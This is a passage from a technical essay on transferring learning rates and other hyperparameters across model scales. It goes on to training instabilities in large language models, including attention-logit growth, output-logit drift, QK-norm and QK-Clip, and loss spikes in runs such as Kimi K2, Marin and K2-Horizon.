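The two teams also reported their results in different units. Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, a difference of 0.01 in loss at 120 billion tokens is equivalent to about 12% more training data. The constants would differ for these models, but even when two curves look almost identical, the gap between them can represent a saving that would matter in an expensive run.

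The best rates that Zhou and colleagues found also differed between parameter groups. At 4 billion parameters, the best rate was 0.00105 for the embedding, almost twice the shared rate of 0.000555, and 0.000286 for the output layer, about half the shared rate. From the smallest model to this one, the width tripled and the best rate for the "rest" group, mainly the attention layers, fell by a factor of 2.8, close to muP's 1/width rule. The embedding's best rate moved up and down with no clear trend. The optima for separate groups may therefore move roughly as muP predicts, even though missing them has little effect on performance.

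### How errors in an exponent grow with distance

When Bjorck and colleagues repeated one sweep with three random seeds, the estimated best learning rate varied by about 2.6%. An error of this size at each end of a fitted range changes the exponent by roughly √2 · 0.026/ln r, where r is the ratio between the longest and shortest training lengths. The change is about 0.013 for a range of 25 to 400 billion tokens, 0.036 for the 80 to 220 billion tokens that Zhou and colleagues used, and 0.054 for the range in Kim and colleagues' fit. Adding more points from the same runs helps less than it seems to, because their errors are correlated.

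An exponent error of 0.054 shifts a prediction by about 18% when the number of tokens grows another 20-fold, as it did for Kim and colleagues. Over a thousandfold extrapolation, an error of 0.05 puts the setting off by a factor of 1000^0.05, or about 1.4. If the exponents for parameters and tokens are both off by 0.05 in the same direction, and both quantities grow a thousandfold, the setting is off by a factor of about 2.

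The choice of law can change the predicted learning rate more than noise in the fit does. Over a thousandfold increase in tokens, the cube-root rule of Shigida and colleagues and the square-root rule of Complete(d)P give learning rates that differ by a factor of about 3.2. Repeating the small sweeps would make each estimate more precise, but it would not show whether the exponent changes at larger scale, as it did between 50 and 760 million parameters. A few runs at the largest size the budget allows would test that and leave less distance to extrapolate.

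## What a misplaced setting costs as models grow

Rescaling rules and fitted laws both predict settings with some error, such as a learning rate 40% too high. The resulting increase in loss depends on how steeply the loss rises around the best value at the larger scale. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) compares this increase with the improvement from using a larger model.

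### Three gaps that shrink with width

They consider networks of growing width n, trained on the same data under a rule such as muP. The infinitely wide network stands in for a very large target model. They define three quantities:

- The loss gap, a_n, is the difference between the best loss at width n and the best loss at infinite width.
- The setting gap, b_n, is the distance between the best settings at width n and the best settings at infinite width.
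- The transfer loss, c_n, is the extra loss of the infinitely wide network when it uses the best settings from width n instead of its own.

Transfer is weak if the best settings approach a limit and the loss still rises measurably around that limit. It is fast if c_n also shrinks faster than a_n. It is useful if tuning a small network and then training one large network gives a lower loss than tuning the large network directly with the same total compute.

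The transfer loss is proportional to b_n² because the loss is flat at its minimum and curves upward on either side. If missing the best learning rate by a factor of two adds 0.02 to the loss, missing it by a factor of √2, which is half as far on a log scale, adds only 0.005.

The loss gap also limits the setting gap. Suppose the loss curves at width n and at infinite width differ by at most ε at every setting. At infinite width, the best setting for width n is then at most 2ε worse than the true best, since each of the two losses being compared can be off by ε. If the curvature is H, then ½H·b_n² ≤ 2ε, so b_n ≤ 2√(ε/H). Ghosh and colleagues also assume that the two curves differ by a similar amount at all settings near the optimum, which makes ε proportional to a_n. The transfer loss therefore shrinks at least as fast as the loss gap.

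If a_n falls as n^(−α) and b_n as n^(−β), the transfer loss falls as n^(−2β), so transfer is fast only if β exceeds α/2.

Ghosh and colleagues trained a four-layer language model on Wikipedia text with Adam, at widths from 128 to 2,048. The reducible loss fell as n^(−0.52), so fast transfer requires β above 0.26. The table shows how much of each gap remains after a 16-fold increase in width, for three possible values of β.

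| β | Loss gap remaining | Transfer loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 24% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 6% |
| 1 | 24% | 0.4% |

The best learning rate at width 128 gave essentially the lowest loss at every larger width, so transfer appeared to be fast. But the experiment did not measure β. That would require a good estimate of the optimum at infinite width and a much finer sweep than this one, which tested learning rates about 20% to 40% apart.

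Ghosh and colleagues proved fast transfer for a simpler case, a network with a fixed random first layer and a last layer fitted by ridge regression. The loss gap and the setting gap for the regression penalty both shrink as 1/n, where n is the network's width. A tenfold increase in width cuts the loss gap to a tenth and the transfer loss to a hundredth.

### When tuning a small model saves compute

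Suppose a developer tunes h settings on a grid with spacing ρ. The grid needs about ρ^(−h) runs, and its best point misses the optimum by about ρ, which raises the loss by about ρ². One run at width n takes compute proportional to n^r. If only the width grows, r is 2, because the number of weights grows as n².

With direct tuning, the whole grid runs at the final width. For a compute budget F, the excess over the best loss at infinite width is roughly

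ρ² + n^(−α), where ρ^(−h) · n^r = F

A wider network lowers n^(−α) but leaves less compute for a fine grid. At the best compromise, the excess falls as F^(−2α/(hα + 2r)).

With transfer, the grid runs at a small width n, followed by one run at a large width M. The excess is then

ρ² + n^(−2β) + M^(−α)

The term n^(−2β) is the transfer loss. The final run can use a constant fraction of the budget, so M^(−α) falls as F^(−α/r). With the best choice of n and ρ, the other two terms fall as F^(−2β/(hβ + r)). For any r, both rates are better than the rate for direct tuning exactly when β exceeds α/2. If β equals α/2, the two strategies improve at the same rate.

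With α = 0.52 and r = 2, a hundredfold increase in the budget cuts the excess to 35% of its former value if a developer tunes one setting directly, and to 46% if they tune four. Transfer can cut it to 30% in both cases, but only if β is at least 0.30 with one setting and 0.54 with four. Transfer therefore has a larger advantage over direct tuning when there are more settings to tune, provided that the best values of those settings settle faster.

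### Why the best learning rate might settle early

Fast transfer is puzzling because the loss keeps improving with width while the best learning rate hardly moves. Ghosh and colleagues propose that a few dominant directions in each weight matrix produce most of the reduction in loss. As width grows, what the network learns along these directions soon stops changing, and it determines the best learning rate. Extra width mainly improves learning along the many remaining directions, where the learning rate matters little.

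They identified the directions from the gradient G and the update ΔW of each weight matrix. For a small step, the change in loss is approximately the sum of the eigenvalues of

S = ½(GᵀΔW + ΔWᵀG)

Each eigenvalue measures how much one direction contributed. The approximation works only if the weights change smoothly during training, so the researchers tracked a running average of the weights, which removes most of the back-and-forth movement between steps. They then added up the contributions of the top k directions over all layers and steps.

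In the Wikipedia experiment, the top 60 directions per matrix accounted for most of the reduction in loss, and their contribution was almost the same at every width. The remaining directions contributed more in wider networks, especially late in training. The part of the loss due to the top directions varied with learning rate in nearly the same way at different widths, and it was lowest at a learning rate close to the one that minimized the full loss. A GPT-2-style model trained on 1 billion tokens of web text gave a similar but less clean result.

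Ghosh and colleagues trained two-layer networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and ranked the images by how much the network relied on the lesser directions to learn them. For the easiest quarter of the images, the best learning rate was about the same at every width. For the hardest 5%, it fell as the network widened, and the best rate for a narrow network did noticeably worse on a wide one. A learning rate chosen for its average loss could therefore transfer well on average but poorly on hard examples. Nobody has yet repeated this test on a language model.

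The evidence for the explanation is partly circular. In the comparison across learning rates, an algorithm chose how many directions to count as dominant by searching for a split that made the dominant parts agree between widths and the remainder flat. It accepted only splits whose best learning rates were close to those of the full loss. Finding such a split shows that the explanation is possible, but a stronger test would fix the split in advance and predict whether transfer will work. The result with 60 directions avoids this problem but covers only one learning rate.

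### Where the optimum drifts or jumps

Ghosh and colleagues also built tasks on which transfer works badly, even under muP. In one, a two-layer network had to classify random points in 64 dimensions as inside or outside a ball that contains half of all such points. The best learning rate kept rising as the network widened, and the fitted β was about α/2. At that ratio, tuning a small network would have no lasting advantage over tuning the large one directly. Transfer probably works badly here because a two-layer network needs an enormous number of units to represent a ball, so even fairly wide networks may train quite differently from the infinitely wide one.

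In another task, the network had to predict a number that depended on 15 of 64 inputs. The best learning rate settled toward 0.1 as the width grew, then jumped at width 8,192. A developer who had swept only narrower networks would have had good reason to choose a rate near 0.1, which was the wrong value at that width.

The loss curve in this task had two valleys, and the optimum jumped from one to the other. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that the two layers reduce the loss in different ways and need different learning rates. When they divided the second layer's rate by 50, the curve had roughly one valley, the optimum became more stable, and the loss was lower. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that separate settings for each type of layer speed up training, and this case suggests that they can also make transfer more reliable.

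In the Wikipedia experiment, Muon performed better than Adam overall, but its best learning rate shifted more with width. The best rate at width 128 became visibly worse than the best one in wide networks. Muon takes a step of about the same size in every direction of a weight matrix, which spreads the reduction in loss over many directions. Only about the top 10 directions contributed the same amount at every width, compared with about 60 under Adam.

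To test this explanation, Ghosh and colleagues used Dion, a related optimizer that equalizes only a limited number of directions. Transfer was nearly perfect when they capped that number at 128, but as poor as Muon's when they let it grow in proportion to the width. The cap also reduced the performance of wide networks.

Other experiments with Muon had better results. On the GPT-2-style model, the best learning rate also moved with width, but the loss was so flat around it that the transferred rate was nearly as good. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) used Muon for some layers and AdamW for others, without weight decay. With a CompleteP-style rule, the best base learning rate stayed about the same across width and depth. A Depth-muP-style rule failed across depth. Using Muon therefore doesn't rule out transfer, but a developer should check it separately rather than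 rely on results from Adam.

Transfer can also fail because of double descent, in which test loss (loss on new data) falls as a model grows, rises as the model starts to fit noise in its training data, then falls again as the model grows further. Kalra and Barkeshli, in *Learning Rates Do Not Transfer Across Double Descent* (2026), found that the learning rate with the best test performance changes sharply across this transition, but stays fairly constant among models well below it and among models well above it. Weight decay and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the data) each made transfer more reliable.

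A small model on one side of the transition is thus a poor guide to a large model on the other. This is probably a minor problem for most language-model pretraining. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, perhaps because common training practices suppress it. The risk may be greater when developers repeat a small dataset many times, since the model then has more chances to fit the noise in the data.

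### Kappa and the errors it counts

In their study of the sixteen versions between the standard rule and muP, Kalra and Barkeshli proposed a single number for how well a rule tolerates errors. They wrote the loss as

L(ν; n) = L_∞ + A·n^(−α) + ½C·n^γ · (ν − ν_∞ − B·n^(−β))²

where ν is the base-2 logarithm of the learning rate, so a change of 1 in ν means a factor of two. The best value approaches ν_∞ as the width n grows, and B·n^(−β) is its remaining drift. The exponent γ describes how the curvature changes with width. (This γ is unrelated to the effective number of hyperparameters.)

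They then changed the units on both axes, dividing the loss above L_∞ by A·n^(−α), the part of the loss that more width would remove, and the distance from ν_∞ by the drift. In these units, the curvature is proportional to n^κ, where

κ = α − 2β + γ

They call transfer robust if κ is negative. If γ is zero, this is the same as the condition for fast transfer, β > α/2.

The estimates were −2.64 for muP and −3.51 for the standard rule. κ was 0.51 for the standard rule with muP's attention scale and 0.88 for muP with the standard attention scale. At 20 tokens per parameter, κ moved toward zero in most versions as weight decay increased.

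When κ is negative and a developer uses the best learning rate from a small model, the error caused by the drift shrinks in proportion to n^(−β) as the small model gets wider, and the loss it adds becomes a smaller share of the remaining loss. But many errors have other causes and need not shrink as the target model grows. If a sweep tests learning rates a factor of two apart, the best one tested can be off by a factor of √2. Random variation between seeds can also move the apparent optimum, and a fitted law can have the wrong constant.

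Suppose the learning rate is off by a fixed amount δ on the log scale. The extra loss is ½C·n^γ·δ², and as a share of A·n^(−α), it is

(Cδ²/2A) · n^(α+γ)

The drift exponent β no longer appears in the expression. If α = 0.5, β = 1 and γ = 0, then κ is −1.5, which counts as robust transfer. But when width increases 16-fold, the extra loss from the same learning-rate error becomes four times as large relative to the loss that further widening could remove.

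To keep the loss penalty at a constant share, the error δ must therefore shrink as n^(−(α+γ)/2). With α = 0.52 and constant curvature, a target model 16 times as wide needs a learning rate about twice as precise. The comparison of direct tuning and transfer allows for this, since its grid becomes finer as the budget grows. A developer who uses the same factor-of-two grid for each generation of models does not gain this precision.

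The published values of κ do not show whether this share rose or fell in Kalra and Barkeshli's experiments. Under muP, the best learning rate hardly changed with width, so a β near zero and a very large β fitted about equally well. Kalra and Barkeshli chose the large value and capped all exponents at 2. Since α + γ equals κ + 2β, α + γ could be as high as 1.36 for muP and 0.50 for the standard rule. A 16-fold increase in width would then multiply the share by up to 43 for muP and up to 4 for the standard rule. With a smaller β, the share could also have fallen. Reporting α + γ alongside κ would show which happened.

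These shares are also measured only against the loss that extra width would remove with the data held fixed. When the data grow too, the total reducible loss is a better basis for comparison.

### Are large models easier to tune?

Lourie and colleagues concluded that large models are less sensitive to their settings. Their evidence included a rise in the share of configurations within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. The share also rose at other thresholds and in the parallel series with random architectures. A developer who only needs to get within a fixed distance of the best loss can therefore find a suitable configuration for a larger model in fewer runs.

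However, as the whole loss surface shrinks toward its floor, a larger share of configurations falls within a fixed distance of the best loss. Under the noisy quadratic model, this share grows as R^(−d/2), where R is the reducible loss and d is the effective number of hyperparameters. This assumes that the surface keeps its shape and that its height above the floor is proportional to R, as in the product formula with fixed H.

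This can be checked roughly against the measured rise. From 4 million to 134 million parameters, model size and data each grew about 32-fold, so compute grew about 1,000-fold. If the loss exponents for parameters and data are both 0.3, then R scales as compute to the power −0.15 and falls by a factor of 2.8. The share of good configurations would then rise from 7.9% to about 13% if d = 1, 22% if d = 2, and 38% if d = 3. The measured 28.1% is between the estimates for d = 2 and d = 3, so much of the increase could have come from the falling reducible loss, with no change in the relative effect of an error on loss.

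Another of their results fits this reading. When they increased either parameters or data, the gap between the best run and the 25th percentile narrowed only slightly if the other was small, but shrank sharply if the other was already large. Reducible loss behaves similarly because it is the sum of a penalty for limited parameters and a penalty for limited data. Reducing one penalty has little effect on the total while the other remains large.

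The band of 0.1 bits per character is also wide. At four to five characters per token, it equals about 0.3 nats per token. The fit by Hoffmann and colleagues gives Chinchilla a reducible loss of 0.25 nats per token, so a model of that size could have more than twice that reducible loss and still lie within the band.

Developers of large models care about small differences in loss because further improvements take so much compute. If the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.15), where C is compute, then a run with an avoidable excess of δ uses

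(1 + δ/R)^(1/0.15)

times as much compute as a well-tuned run would need to reach the same loss. Here R is the reducible loss that the run would have had with the best settings. The table gives the extra compute for a fixed excess of 0.01 and for an excess of 1% of R.

| Reducible loss R | Extra compute for an excess of 0.01 | Extra compute for an excess of 1% of R |
|---|---|---|
| 1.66 (70 million parameters, 5 billion tokens) | 4% | 7% |
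| 1.0 | 7% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 24% | 7% |
| 0.25 (Chinchilla) | 30% | 7% |

Reducing the reducible loss from 1.0 to 0.3 takes about 3,000 times as much compute. If an error in the learning rate adds 0.01 to the loss at both scales, the extra compute needed to offset it rises from 7% to 24% of a much larger budget. To keep it at 7%, the curvature of the loss around the best learning rate has to fall in proportion to the reducible loss, so that the same error adds only 0.003 at the larger scale. For the percentage to shrink as models grow, the curvature has to fall faster than the reducible loss.

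The share of reducible loss is therefore the more useful unit for a developer, because a given share corresponds to the same percentage of compute at every scale. In the earlier example, where a mistake adds 0.05 to the loss, the 70-million-parameter model would have used about 1.2 times as much compute as necessary, and Chinchilla about 3.4 times as much.

The falling effective number of hyperparameters is better evidence that large models are easier to tune, because it would make tuning easier even when the target is a fixed share of the reducible loss. But this evidence is about how easily random search finds a good configuration. It doesn't show that a given error in the learning rate raises the loss less in larger models, since the loss could be as steep as before, or steeper, in the one direction that still matters.

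A direct test would be to count how many configurations at each size fall within, say, 5% of the best reducible loss. That requires a good estimate of the loss floor. When Lourie and colleagues fitted separate samples of 128 runs at each of four small sizes, the estimated floors varied widely. At a reducible loss of 0.3, an error of 0.1 in the floor means that the extra compute needed to offset a 0.01 excess in loss could be from 18% to 38%. Researchers can avoid estimating the floor by training well-tuned models with somewhat less compute and finding which one matches the loss of the badly tuned run. At frontier scale, that would take several more runs of nearly full size.

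## Training failures that appear only at larger scale

A badly tuned run often finishes normally with a somewhat higher loss, but in some large runs the loss spikes or diverges under settings that worked well on smaller models. A small-scale map of final loss can miss this kind of failure because a quantity inside the network may grow with scale without affecting the loss until it is large enough to destabilize training.

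As an invented example, suppose an internal quantity equals 20 in a model with 100 million parameters, grows as the 0.3 power of the parameter count, and ruins training once it passes 100.

| Parameters | Quantity | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 20 | Stable |
| 1 billion | 40 | Stable |
| 10 billion | 80 | Stable |
| 100 billion | 159 | Fails |

The quantity passes 100 at about 21 billion parameters, so every smaller run appears stable, and a loss law fitted to those runs does not predict the problem. A developer who recorded the quantity could extrapolate it only roughly. An exponent of 0.25 would move the crossing to about 62 billion parameters, and an exponent of 0.35 to about 10 billion. The developer would also need to know that the limit is 100, and could not learn this from stable runs.

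### Attention that collapses onto single tokens

When a transformer processes a token, each attention head takes a weighted average of information from that token and the ones before it. To set the weights, it compares a query vector q from the current token with a key vector k from each token it can attend to:

z = q · k / √d

Here d is the number of entries in each vector, and the scores z are the attention logits. Softmax makes each weight proportional to e^z and scales the weights to add up to one.

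Suppose an attention head gives two tokens logits of 2 and 1, so their weights are 73% and 27%. Queries and keys each come from a trained weight matrix, so doubling both matrices quadruples the logits to 8 and 4, and the weights become 98% and 2%. Doubling both matrices again gives logits of 32 and 16, and the second token's weight falls to about one ten-millionth. The head's output now comes almost entirely from the first token. This is hard to reverse by training, because a weight p responds to changes in its logit in proportion to p(1 − p), which has fallen from 0.2 to almost zero.

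The developers of a vision model with 22 billion parameters encountered a training failure in which attention logits grow too large. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced it in small language models in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*. Their measurements suggest that the logits grow because the query and key vectors get longer, not because they align more closely.

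The usual remedy is QK-norm. If it rescales every query and key to length √d, no logit can exceed √d (about 11 for vectors with 128 entries) before any learned multiplier. The weight matrices can still grow, but this no longer enlarges the logits.

### Output logits that drift

A language model's last layer outputs a logit y for each token in the vocabulary. The probability of token i is e^(yᵢ)/Z, where Z is the sum of e^y over the vocabulary. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. The loss therefore doesn't constrain the average logit.

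Wortsman and colleagues trained a model with only 2.4 million parameters at a learning rate of 0.1. Toward the end of training, the output logits became very negative, and the loss diverged. Google had already encountered this failure in its 540-billion-parameter model PaLM and added a penalty called z-loss, equal to 0.0001 · (log Z)². If log Z drifts to −100, the penalty adds 1 to the loss, which pushes the logits back. In the small models, z-loss prevented the failure. Weight decay also prevented it in the larger models that Wortsman and colleagues tested.

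A shift can ruin training even though it has no effect on the probabilities. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) explains this by combining an earlier account of the drift with the effect of rounding.

Adam causes the average output logit to drift. For each training example, the gradients with respect to the output logits add up to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the average logit unchanged. Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, and the results need not add up to zero. Suppose three gradients are −0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and their recent sizes are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. After division they become −1, 2 and 1, which add up to 2. Over many steps, such imbalances can move the average logit a long way.

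Rounding makes the drift harmful. Developers usually do most of the arithmetic in BF16, a 16-bit format that stores large numbers coarsely. Near 1, the values it can store are about 0.008 apart, but just below 1,000 they are multiples of 4. If two tokens have logits of 996 and 997.5, both logits round to 996. The tokens then become equally likely, although the second should be about 4.5 times as likely as the first.

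To test this, Chen and colleagues trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, varying only the precision of the last layer. Models that stored and computed this layer in 16 bits failed first. Models that stored it in 32 bits but computed in 16 failed later, and those that used 32 bits throughout stayed stable with all five random seeds. The output logits grew even in the stable runs. Three methods kept the rounding error small and prevented the failure at 16-bit precision: z-loss, subtracting the average output vector after every step, and training the last layer with plain gradient descent plus momentum instead of AdamW. The last two stop the drift directly.

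These runs used a very high learning rate (0.1) and no weight decay. Chen and colleagues warn that their findings may not fully transfer to spikes in larger models trained with ordinary settings.

### Provoking the failures with high learning rates

Wortsman and colleagues measured how badly models of different sizes coped with a wide range of learning rates. Their measure, learning-rate sensitivity, is

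average over η of [min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ\*]

where ℓ(η) is the final loss at learning rate η, ℓ₀ is the loss before training, and ℓ\* is the best loss in the sweep. They averaged over seven rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. The minimum stops a diverging run from counting as worse than an untrained model.

For example, suppose the best loss is 3.0 and the loss before training is 10.4. Five learning rates finish 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0.1 above the best, and two diverge, each counted as 7.4 above it. The sensitivity is (0.4 + 2 × 7.4)/7, or 2.17. If one of the runs that finished 0.1 above the best diverges instead, sensitivity rises to 3.21. Doubling the excess loss of every stable run would raise it only to 2.23. When some runs diverge, the measure therefore depends mostly on how many tested rates lie beyond the stability boundary, and only slightly on curvature near the optimum.

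Without QK-norm, the learning rate at which training diverged fell as models grew. With QK-norm, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully even at a learning rate of 0.3. Sensitivity to the learning rate still rose with model size, and it rose faster with added layers than with added width. A longer warmup reduced this sensitivity, especially in the larger models.

In these experiments, muP kept the best learning rate fixed as models grew, but it didn't reduce sensitivity or remove the need for QK-norm at high learning rates.

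The rise in sensitivity is compatible with the finding by Lourie and colleagues that good configurations fill more of the search space in larger models. A larger model can have more settings close to the best loss and still do worse on average over a range that includes divergent runs. Wortsman and colleagues trained every model on about 13 billion tokens by default, instead of increasing the data with model size. Their largest model, with 4.8 billion parameters, therefore had fewer than 3 tokens per parameter.

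### Predicting a failure from internal trends

Wortsman and colleagues also tried to predict a failure from smaller models. They recorded the largest attention logit in the first layer after 2,000 steps, at several model sizes and learning rates. Every run in which it exceeded 10,000 had diverged. For a learning rate of 0.01, a curve fitted to the smaller models passed 10,000 at the next size, 4.8 billion parameters. They trained that model without QK-norm, and it diverged, with its largest logit close to the extrapolated value.

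The limit of 10,000 on attention logits came from runs that had already failed. To test whether a small model could have revealed it, the researchers forced the attention logits of a 10-million-parameter model to various sizes. Its loss began to worsen at around 1,000. At 10,000, its loss was worse than that of a model with no attention layers, which predicts each token from the previous one alone.

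Later measurements suggest that no single limit on attention logits applies to every model. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) found a largest attention logit of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished and widely used model. Between 26 and 28 of its heads had logits above 100. These heads put most of their attention on particular tokens regardless of the text, as is common in trained models. The logits hardly grew during further training. An alarm set at 1,000 would go off for this model even though it works normally, so a steady rise may be a better warning sign than a high value.

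Wortsman and colleagues also used internal trends to look for problems that earlier reports had barely documented. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size plus a small constant ε, usually 0.00000001, which prevents division by zero. In their models, gradients shrank as model size and learning rate increased. When a gradient's typical size has fallen to ε, the constant halves the update, and at a tenth of ε the update is only about 9% of its intended size.

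At 4.8 billion parameters and a learning rate of 0.3, the gradients had become about as small as ε, the constant that the Adam optimizer adds to the denominator of its updates. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ made training diverge. Developers seldom include ε in a sensitivity map, and a map made on small models would probably have shown that changing it had little effect.

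### Kimi K2 and Muon

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active per token. Its developers chose the Muon optimizer because their earlier models had learned more from the same data with it than with AdamW. In *QK-Clip*, a post on the blog kexue.fm, one of them recalls that Moonlight, an earlier model with 16 billion parameters, showed little sign of trouble. Its largest attention logit rose to about 120, then fell without intervention. In a later test with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, the logits quickly passed 1,000. According to the report, values this large usually cause instability, including large loss spikes and sometimes divergence.

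The standard remedies did not suit the model. It could not use QK-norm because its attention layers store keys in a compressed form and never fully rebuild them when generating text. Capping the logits limited their final values, but the underlying products of queries and keys could keep growing. Lower learning rates and stronger weight decay for the query and key weights also failed. Normalizing only some parts of the queries and keys controlled the logits but hurt performance on long texts.

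QK-Clip changes the weights directly. If an attention head's largest logit S exceeds 100 after a training step, QK-Clip multiplies that head's query and key weights by √(100/S). For a logit of 144, it multiplies both sets of weights by 0.83, which brings the logit back to 100. The actual model needs a slightly different rule for some of the weights. An early version clipped every head in a layer together, but only a few heads had growing logits, so the repeated clipping also shrank the weights of heads that didn't need it.

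In the final run, clipping began at about step 7,000 of 220,000. After about step 70,000, every head stayed below 100 without clipping. The model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, which is good evidence that the recipe works at that size. But nobody trained the full model without clipping, so it is unknown whether such a run would have failed.

The blog post suggests that Muon is more prone to this problem because its equal steps in every direction are more likely to enlarge directions of a weight matrix that are already large. Attention then multiplies queries by keys, which compounds the growth. The author also saw very large attention logits in DeepSeek-V3, a model trained with Adam, so the problem isn't unique to Muon.

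Muon can still be unstable at high learning rates when used with QK-Clip. *Musec* (2026) tested this combination on three small language models. At the highest learning rate, two failed to converge and the third finished with a much worse loss.

### Marin's 32-billion-parameter run

Marin, an open lab that publishes its experiments as they happen, trained a 32-billion-parameter model using a recipe that had worked at 8 billion. It left out QK-norm because its 8-billion-parameter run and a trial at 70 billion had both been stable without it.

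The 32-billion-parameter model had more loss spikes than either of the other two, though at first it recovered from them quickly. The team tightened its limit on gradient size, then limited unusually large updates, and then skipped those updates. These measures may have made the spikes milder but did not stop them. By step 80,000, after about 2.7 trillion tokens, the spikes had become unavoidable. Rebuilding the optimizer's state helped for only a few thousand steps, and switching to the Muon optimizer did not solve the problem.

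The developers then added QK-norm to the attention layers, kept the existing weights and gradually raised the learning rate again. The loss jumped at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared. QK-norm is the most likely reason, since restarting with a rebuilt optimizer had not worked. Z-loss was already in use during the unstable phase, so it was not enough to prevent this kind of failure.

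Size alone cannot explain the instability, because a larger trial model was stable. However, Marin's developers don't report how long that trial ran, so it may have ended before instability would have appeared. They also note that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without QK-norm, and suggest that other settings might make it unnecessary.

### K2-Horizon's six models

*K2-Horizon* (2026) provides the most detailed comparison across sizes, covering six open models and including their complete training logs. The report counts a spike when the loss exceeds its recent level by more than five times its usual fluctuation, and a rollback when the developers return to a checkpoint more than 250 steps back. The table includes spikes in parts of training that the developers later discarded.

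| Model | Steps | Spikes | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 67 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 226 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 509 | 43 | 3.9 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 105 | 13 | 1.2 |
| 36 billion (4 billion active) | 1,100,000 | 33 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 375 billion (23 billion active) | 450,000 | 376 | 40 | 8.9 |

The largest model was the least stable, but the 7-billion-parameter model was the second least stable. The 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models saw the same batches in the same order, so the data alone cannot explain the difference in their stability. The largest model differed from the middle four in data, batch size and normalization layers as well as size, so the comparison can't show how much of its instability was due to size.

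The loss curves did not show these differences. When the team divided each model's loss by its final value, the curves for the four models from 3.7 to 36 billion parameters nearly coincided, even though the 7-billion-parameter model needed 43 rollbacks and the 3.7-billion-parameter model needed one. The curves leave out the stretches of training discarded in rollbacks, so they don't show how much work it took to keep each run going.

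### Sudden spikes

Large training runs have had sudden jumps in loss, or spikes, for years, and slow growth in logits does not explain all of them. *COPUS* (2026) notes that PaLM's developers saw roughly 20. Each time, they restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipped the batches that had triggered the spike. The developers of OPT, an open model from Meta, lowered the learning rate before restarting.

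The evidence suggests that loss spikes come from an interaction between the data and the state of the model, rather than from particular texts alone. When PaLM's developers replayed the same batches from other checkpoints, the spikes did not return. In small models, Chen and colleagues found that skipping the triggering batches only postponed the next spike.

The largest K2-Horizon model had a similar problem near step 199,540. The developers resumed training ten times from nearby checkpoints. Six attempts reached that point, and five of them spiked within a few steps of one another. Going back about 3,500 steps got the run past it, but more spikes soon followed.

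A model with two weights shows how the loss can spike when it is already low. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a network with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, which is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1. At those points, the steepest curvature is w₁² + w₂², and gradient descent overshoots further with each step if the learning rate times this curvature exceeds 2. At w₁ = w₂ = 1, the curvature is 2, so a learning rate of 0.25 is safe. At w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1/3, the loss is also zero, but the curvature is about 9.1, so the same rate makes any small deviation grow.

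Another possible cause is Adam's running estimate of gradient size. If the gradients change suddenly, the estimate lags and the next few steps can be too large. *COPUS* attributes the spikes it saw after increases in batch size to this lag. It is still unclear which mechanism causes most spikes in large runs.

Gradient size predicts a training failure only shortly before it happens. In K2-Horizon's largest model, unusually large gradients in the ten steps before a given point nearly doubled the odds of a spike there, but earlier ones had no measurable effect. *MSign* (2026) likewise found that gradients exploded immediately before each failure in models from 5 million to 3 billion parameters.

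### Separating size from other causes

Large runs usually differ from small ones in more than the number of parameters, so a failure that appears only in a large run may have another cause.

Some failures depend on training length. Wortsman and colleagues found that halving or doubling the number of steps hardly changed learning-rate sensitivity, but their default setup included both QK-norm and z-loss. Chen and colleagues left out z-loss and trained models with 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times the amount that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. Two runs with different learning rates had almost the same loss curve for most of training. Then the run with the higher rate stopped improving and its loss rose until the end, a failure that a short test at the final model size would have missed.

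In the invented example, the quantity might also grow as the 0.2 power of the number of training tokens. Training the 10-billion-parameter model on ten times as many tokens would then raise the quantity from 80 to about 126, past the limit. A developer who had varied only model size would still expect a stable run.

The learning-rate schedule affects when spikes occur. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an earlier model from the K2-Horizon team, reports that most spikes came in the first 40% of training, as the learning rate fell. In K2-Horizon's 0.9-billion-parameter model, which also used a falling rate, 91% of spikes came in the first 40% of training, compared with only 43% to 67% in the models that kept a constant rate. The K2-Horizon team suspects that the constant-rate models continued to spike because their learning rate was still high late in training.

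A developer can test whether limited numerical precision is causing a failure by repeating the calculation with more bits, as Chen and colleagues did. If changing only to 32-bit arithmetic prevents the failure, size alone is not the cause. Rounding can also cause failures outside the output layer. Chen and colleagues cite work that traced instability late in training to rounding in the attention gradients.

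Hardware faults often stop a run, but a faulty chip could also corrupt a calculation while the run continues. Replaying the steps can help show whether this happened, since a random fault should not recur in the same place. The repeated spikes near step 199,540 in K2-Horizon's largest model therefore probably had another cause.

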